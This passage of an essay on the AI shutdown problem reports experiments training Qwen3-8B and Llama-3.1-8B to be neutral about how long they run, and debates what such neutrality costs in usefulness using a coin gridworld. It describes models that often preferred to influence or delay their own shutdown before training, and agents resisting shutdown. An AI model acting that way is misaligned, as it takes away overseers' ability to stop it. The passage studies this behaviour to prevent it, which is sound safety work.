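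Training lowered the average probability of influencing shutdown over 500 such prompts from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. For both models, the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the more likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. Greater randomness can't explain this, because it would have pulled the probabilities towards 0.5. On control prompts, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown when that improved the result at every length, as a neutral agent should. Llama became less likely to influence shutdown even then, so it may have learned something cruder than neutrality, such as leaving shutdown times alone.

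These results are the closest link so far between a theorem about shutdown and the behaviour of trained models. Thornley had proved that agents without preferences about length, if they meet some further conditions, won't give anything up to change when they shut down. Training for the first property moved both models towards the second, although neither fully reached it. But the models were small and chose between written options with stated probabilities. Nobody has yet shown that the trained property persists in a capable agent with bad goals, which is the case the proposal is meant for. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that instilling the property robustly might be as hard as giving an agent good goals.

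### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that what makes neutral agents safe also makes them perform poorly, and compares them to someone with a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you will be richer if you don't pay, so you shouldn't pay. Someone who reasons this way ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does the best it can for each possible length of its life, but ignores that it could make its life longer.

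In Thorstad's gridworld, an agent has two moves, or five if it first steps on the delay button. Suppose it can reach one coin in two moves and both coins in five. An ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects two coins. A neutral agent delays half the time and collects 1.5 on average. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares each agent only with the most it could have collected in the number of moves it chose. The neutral agent's loss can grow without limit as the longer route offers more coins. If that route led to 100 coins, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one 50.5 on average, and both would still get perfect scores.

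Cullen and colleagues don't dispute this. They write that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness, but that an agent could score well on that measure only by preferring longer trajectories, which might lead it to resist shutdown. The agents' high usefulness scores are therefore evidence that the training worked as intended, but not that the agents lost little usefulness in the usual sense.

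Thornley's defence relies on the earlier point that a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come. In the mayor's speech example, a neutral agent doesn't toss a coin, and it loses only the half point it could have gained by interfering. That loss is unavoidable for an agent that doesn't interfere. The 50-coin loss arises only when an agent can choose the length of its run with certainty.

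This defence answers the most dramatic version of the charge, but not all of it. People sometimes want an agent to keep itself running. For example, an assistant on a long project might need to spend a few minutes renewing the lease on its server, but a neutral agent would have no reason to do so unless renewal was part of its task. To find out how often this would matter, Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents to be neutral and measure their performance without adjusting for length.
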